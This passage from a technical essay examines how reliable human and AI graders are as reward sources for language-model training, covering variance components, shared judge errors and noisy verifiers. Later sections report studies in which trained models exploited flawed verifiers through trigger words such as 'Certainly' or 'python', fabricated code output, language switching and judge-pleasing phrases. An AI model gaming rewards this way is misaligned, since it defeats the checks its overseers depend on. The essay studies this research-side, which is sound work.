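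A stable disagreement may not be about values, since a reviewer who always misreads one kind of table will also repeat the mistake. The evidence is stronger if the disagreement follows a known difference between raters, such as profession or country, and persists after they discuss the case. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of conversations varied with the raters' identity and culture, and agreement stayed low even with 100 ratings per item.

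When people's interests conflict, someone also has to decide how much each person counts. Zheng and colleagues found that an AI judge asked to weigh the travelers' wishes changed its weights slightly each time a plan was reworded. For groups of eight, this typically moved the score by 14% of the standard deviation between versions. Fixing the weights before scoring removes that noise, but no agreement study can determine what the weights should be.

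### Collecting grades that can separate the components

To estimate all five components in the memo example, a study needs several prompts, at least two responses to each prompt, and at least two raters who score every response. It cannot separate differences between prompts from differences between responses if each prompt has only one response, or a response's quality from the rater's error if each response has only one rater.

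Suppose three reviewers each grade four memos on 32 questions, 384 grades in all. An analysis of variance gives five mean squares:

| Mean square | Expected value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 12 × prompt + 3 × response + 4 × rater by prompt + residual | 6.50 |
| Responses within prompts | 3 × response + residual | 0.70 |
| Raters | 128 × rater + 4 × rater by prompt + residual | 7.05 |
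| Rater by prompt | 4 × rater by prompt + residual | 0.65 |
| Residual | residual | 0.25 |

Each multiplier is the number of grades that share an effect. For example, three grades share each memo's quality, so the response component is (0.70 − 0.25) / 3, or 0.15. The other components are calculated the same way.

To separate a reviewer's stable reactions from inconsistency, the same people need to grade a second time. For an AI judge, the study should also vary the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out that one judge with one prompt provides no variance component of its own, and recommends several phrasings because they reveal differences even in a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

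If three reviewers can't all grade every question, two can grade each one, and the pair can vary from question to question. The within-prompt SNR for one rater needs only the response and residual components, and each pair's grades help estimate both.

### How precise is the result?

The within-prompt SNR depends on the ratio of two mean squares, 0.70 / 0.25, which is 2.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by the number of raters, three, gives an SNR of 0.6. With normally distributed scores and a study of this size, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 2.0 to 4.0. The corresponding intervals are about 0.33 to 1.0 for the SNR and 0.25 to 0.50 for reliability.

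Anyone starting from a published reliability interval can get the same answer by putting each end into rho / (1 − rho). Converting the margin of error instead would be wrong, because the SNR's interval is asymmetric, extending 0.27 below the estimate and 0.4 above it. For the mean of three reviewers, both ends triple, to 1.0 and 3.0.

Given this range, this trainer may need two to four times as many responses with one reviewer as with perfect grades. Quadrupling the study to 128 questions would narrow the SNR range to about 0.45 to 0.78.

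More questions would barely improve the estimate of the rater component, which is based on only three people. Even if all the other components were known exactly, its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 2.2. Across that interval, the SNR could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.42 if each memo gets a different reviewer. Giving the whole group to one reviewer avoids both the rater noise and the uncertainty about its size.

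The same problem affects studies of AI judges that try only a few prompts. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 AI models rate classroom transcripts on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They analyzed variation in the squared differences between these ratings and a measure of how much the students learned, so their components are not those of a reward. The kind of prompt accounted for an estimated 2% of this variation, with an interval from 0% to 58%. Hardy and Kim take the width as a sign that prompts occasionally cause large errors, but a small number of prompts would produce a wide interval anyway. The interval was about as wide for the seven aspects of teaching (1% to 62%) and much narrower for the 16 models (2% to 18%).

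## What happens when raters share mistakes, and does training show it?

A bigger agreement study gives a more precise SNR, but a mistake that every reviewer makes, such as overrating confident prose, still counts as signal.

To see the effect, split the true score into real quality and shared error:

score = overall mean + quality + shared error + independent error

Quality is what the trainer wants to reward. Let the variances be 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for shared error and 0.2 for independent error, with the three parts unrelated to each other. Any two reviewers have the first two parts in common, so their agreement is 0.80 and the apparent SNR is 4. But only quality is really signal:

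real SNR = quality variance / (shared variance + independent variance) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

Averaging the grades of several reviewers shrinks only the independent error:

| Reviewers per memo | Reliability of the mean | Apparent SNR | Real SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 36 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 1 | No limit | 1.7 |

The ceiling depends on r, the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6:

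real SNR of k raters = real SNR of one rater × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The multiplier is the effective number of independent raters, and it never exceeds 1/r.

The grades alone can't show how much of the 0.8 covariance between two reviewers comes from quality. A trusted score for the same memos can, if it is on the same scale and unaffected by the reviewers' preference for confident prose. Its covariance with one reviewer's grades would be 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 would be shared error. If the trusted experts also like confident prose, part of the shared error will again be counted as quality.

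Shared and independent errors also affect training differently, even when they lower the real SNR equally. Independent errors push the model in a different direction on each memo and average out over thousands of memos. The reviewers' shared preference for confidence pushes it the same way every time, so the model learns to sound confident.

### AI judges make many of the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine AI judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise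 that number above 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right for 72.0% of pairs, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli also tried weighting the more accurate judges more heavily and estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes. On four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

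Krippendorff's alpha for the same verdicts was 0.55. The formula converts this to an SNR of 1.2 for one judge and 11 for the average of nine, which would make the panel's votes 92% signal. The votes are probably that repeatable, but the 92% includes the mistakes the judges share.

Ambiguity can't be the main explanation for the shared mistakes, although some of them may be reasonable readings of sentences that people also often disagreed about. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with fixed correct choices, they were equivalent to 2.0. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

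All nine judges also tended to favor the first answer on RewardBench. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this bias in 21 judges by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, chose one position about 69% of the time, yet its test-retest reliability was 0.992, the highest in the study. Treating 0.992 as rho would give an SNR of 124.

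On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, the same judge's kappa with those answers was 0.289. Because this kappa compares the judge with the truth, we square it, which gives a reliability of 0.08 and an SNR of 0.09. The judge's retest reliability of 0.992 comes from another benchmark, but average retest reliability was only slightly lower on JudgeBench (0.91 against 0.94), so the difference between benchmarks explains little of the gap between 0.992 and 0.289. Most judges did better than this one. Of the 16 tested for both retest reliability and position bias, only two had a retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 10 percentage points.

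A trainer can easily remove most position bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, but not by adding judges with the same bias.

Collecting several verdicts from one judge helps even less than adding judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes of repeated verdicts on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 answer pairs. For judges from the Qwen3 family, the errors in repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so five verdicts were equivalent to at most 1.05 independent ones. The smallest judge agreed with itself almost perfectly but did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 46.3% from one verdict, 47.5% from three and 48.2% from five.

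For MiniMax judges, the correlation was about 0.7, and five verdicts were worth 1.3 or 1.4 independent ones. Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

### Errors shared by a group of responses

One grader can also make the same mistake on several responses to a prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied rule-based verifiers, which are programs that compare a model's answer with the correct one. Across 24,998 groups of eight answers to math problems, the errors within a group had an ICC of 0.53. By the formula for correlated raters, eight such errors carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

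That figure probably overstates the harm to group-relative training, because a group produces no update when the verifier rejects every answer. The harm is greater when the verifier rejects only some correct answers, such as those written as fractions, because training then discourages correct answers for their format.

Xin also warns that differences in problem difficulty may explain part of the correlation. For instance, a verifier that mainly rejects correct answers can make only a few errors on a problem the model always gets wrong.

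Xin recomputed the advantages with four versions of the verifier to see the effect on training. Any two versions gave at least one advantage a different sign in no more than 0.83% of groups. This suggests that the choice of version matters little, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes that all four make.

### When labels are noisier than the reward

Disagreement can also make a reward look worse than it is. Suppose a trainer collects 10,000 memo grades, each from one reviewer, and trains a reward model on them. The variances are 0.25 for quality, 0.05 for shared error and 0.70 for independent error, so agreement between two reviewers would be only 0.30, which converts to an SNR of 0.43.

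The reward model learns what grade a memo with given features gets on average. Independent errors have nothing to do with the features, so they largely cancel over thousands of memos, while the bonus for confident prose remains. In ordinary linear regression, the error variance left in the predictions is roughly

independent error variance × number of features / number of labels

With 50 features, this is 0.70 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.0035. If the features capture everything the reviewers respond to, the real SNR of the learned reward is 0.25 / (0.05 + 0.0035), or 4.7, which is eleven times the SNR calculated from the labels.

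The same calculation for the first set of variances gives a real SNR of about 1.7, well below the 4 implied by agreement. Label agreement can therefore underestimate a reward model's SNR when most of the error is independent, and overestimate it when most of the error is shared.

Unlike this regression, real reward models can miss features that matter, and they may generalize poorly to new memos. Their remaining errors also stay the same each time the model scores a memo, so rerunning it won't reveal them. You can estimate these errors by training two reward models on separate halves of the labels and comparing their scores for new memos on the same question. The comparison still won't show the raters' shared error, because both models learn it.

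*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes another case in which errors in labels and rewards differ. One study used a model's most common answer to each problem as the answer key. Early in training, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong key. The 92% may overstate how well the method works, because when most answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything also has high accuracy.

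### Training on verdicts flipped at random

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that the sign of J determines whether a model improves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran every setting five times for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty.

Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt. The two kappa columns apply Kraemer's formula to problems that the model solves 12.8% or 50% of the time:

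| False positives | False negatives | J | Kappa at 12.8% | Kappa at 50% | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The results change direction at about J = 0, as predicted. Kappa also helps explain why the two settings with a J of 0.3 differ. At the model's starting level, kappa is five times higher for the verifier that makes only false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate the difference to their formulas for late training, but under those formulas a verifier without false negatives should do better. It did worse here because good answers were still rare.

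The last row doesn't fit the conversion. With a kappa of 0.01 or less, the reward is almost pure noise, so the model should have declined slowly, but it lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write responses over the length limit, which the training software scores as zero. The errors would then no longer be random, and J would fall below −0.1.

The experiment also can't confirm that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same result, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data.

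### One error rate, four patterns

Plesner and colleagues, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, kept the error rate at 10% and changed which errors occurred together. Their models wrote eight programs for each Python problem, and the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. The noise inverted either single test results, all three results for one program, one test's results for the whole group, or every result in the group. They then scored the trained models on 90 validation problems with the correct test results:

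| Noise during training | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

An agreement study pooled over all test results could not distinguish these patterns, because two verifiers with independent 10% error rates would agree on 82% of results under all four. The patterns differ within groups. If all eight programs in a group pass every test, inverting the whole group's results turns eight perfect scores into eight zeros, so the advantages stay at zero and the model doesn't change. Inverting the results for just one program wrongly gives it a large negative advantage. With scores near 0.9, many groups probably consist entirely of programs that pass every test, which would explain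 why errors on individual programs harm training more.

Both models did better with the two group-wide patterns, though the exact differences are uncertain because most settings had only one or two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group inversion for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. The score without noise, averaged over two late evaluations, was 0.890. The observed loss was less than one point up to 20% noise, 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so these results don't establish a safe level of noise.

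Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages. At a noise rate of 30%, the expected update is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the clean one, and matching the precision of clean training would take about 1 / 0.4² ≈ 6 times as many groups. A loss of two points seems small in comparison. One likely reason is that the runs repeated the same 374 training problems many times with fresh noise on each pass, so the errors could average out. The noise also didn't affect the penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the model got some clean signal at every noise rate.

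A real grader's blind spots don't change at random from one pass to the next. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI models that predicted whether a program would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 at step 39, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. This suggests that the model was learning to get high rewards from the judge instead of writing correct programs. Each judge had only one run, and the two judges differed in both the number and the kind of their errors, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

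### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built predictable errors into a verifier. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums with decimals. The models answered about 20% correctly before training and about 90% after training with a correct verifier.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
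| Random false positives or false negatives | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stalls at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

The models could learn to avoid false negatives. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then kept improving at arithmetic. False positives let the models get the reward without being right. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate approached 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then passed, so the models had little left to learn from.

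According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with a correct verifier. Accuracy was much lower with "python" because the models wrote code and invented its output, whereas they put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal reasoning.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by computing correct advantages for the early answers and averaging them over the answers that contain the trigger. A common trigger tends to cause collapse if its average is negative and a stall if it is positive.

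Agreement statistics would not predict either outcome. The verifier with a trigger word is a fixed rule, so two copies of it agree on every answer, which makes kappa 1 and the apparent SNR infinite.

Even the real SNR can look acceptable at the start of training. Suppose 20% of early answers are correct and the trigger appears in 10% of all answers, right or wrong. J is then 0.9, the squared correlation between verdict and truth is 0.64, and the real SNR is 1.8. As the model learns to use the trigger, J falls towards zero.

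A verifier with a lower error rate can lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it ended with a lower score. It rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

With a correct verifier on every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a correct verifier on every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger in most cases.

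Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies, most of which fit this pattern, and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Real AI judges have weaknesses like the trigger words. In one training run, over 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, however, incomplete unit tests passed some wrong programs, which raised the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model didn't learn to exploit the tests.

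But random errors aren't always harmless. Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a math benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. J is still 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no signal. As Gupta and Joshi recount, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause is clipping (which may amplify habits the model already has), test problems in Qwen's training data, or a stronger starting model. Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the broader idea that training tolerates wrong labels. They found that 16.4%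 of the supposedly wrong labels they had built from a model's mistakes were correct, and that truly wrong labels lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 9 points. A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the reward had a high SNR, but a comparison run with random rewards would show how much of the gain came from something other than the reward's signal.

### Measuring agreement and then training

Most of these experiments start from a correct verifier and add errors of a known kind. This tests the theory well, but it doesn't test whether a kappa or an ICC measured on real graders predicts what happens when a model trains on their grades. Few studies both measure agreement among real graders and train a model on their grades.

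*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes close to testing what happens when raters share mistakes. Its experiments train AI judges to imitate a "gold-standard" judge, measure their agreement with it, and then use their scores to train other models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models learned to exploit judges that didn't reason before scoring, regardless of the judge's size. Models trained on reasoning judges produced outputs that the gold-standard judge also overrated. Measuring agreement with the gold-standard judge could not have revealed this problem, because the judges trained to imitate it had the same weakness.

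*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favorable case. People checked 200 answers to factual questions, half from before training and half from after. Their agreement with most judges rose after training, reaching 95% for Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had supplied the reward. No judge accepted an answer that people had rejected. However, with only 100 answers per stage, the check could have missed a false positive rate of a few percent. Short factual answers are also much easier to check than memos.

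Accuracy partly predicts how training turns out. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while those at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based one raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on math.

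A direct test would measure agreement within prompts among several real graders and use trusted labels to estimate how much of their error is shared. It would then train one model on a single grader's scores and another on the panel's average. The model trained on the average should learn faster if the graders' errors are mostly independent. If the errors are mostly shared, both models should improve at about the same rate and develop the same flaws.
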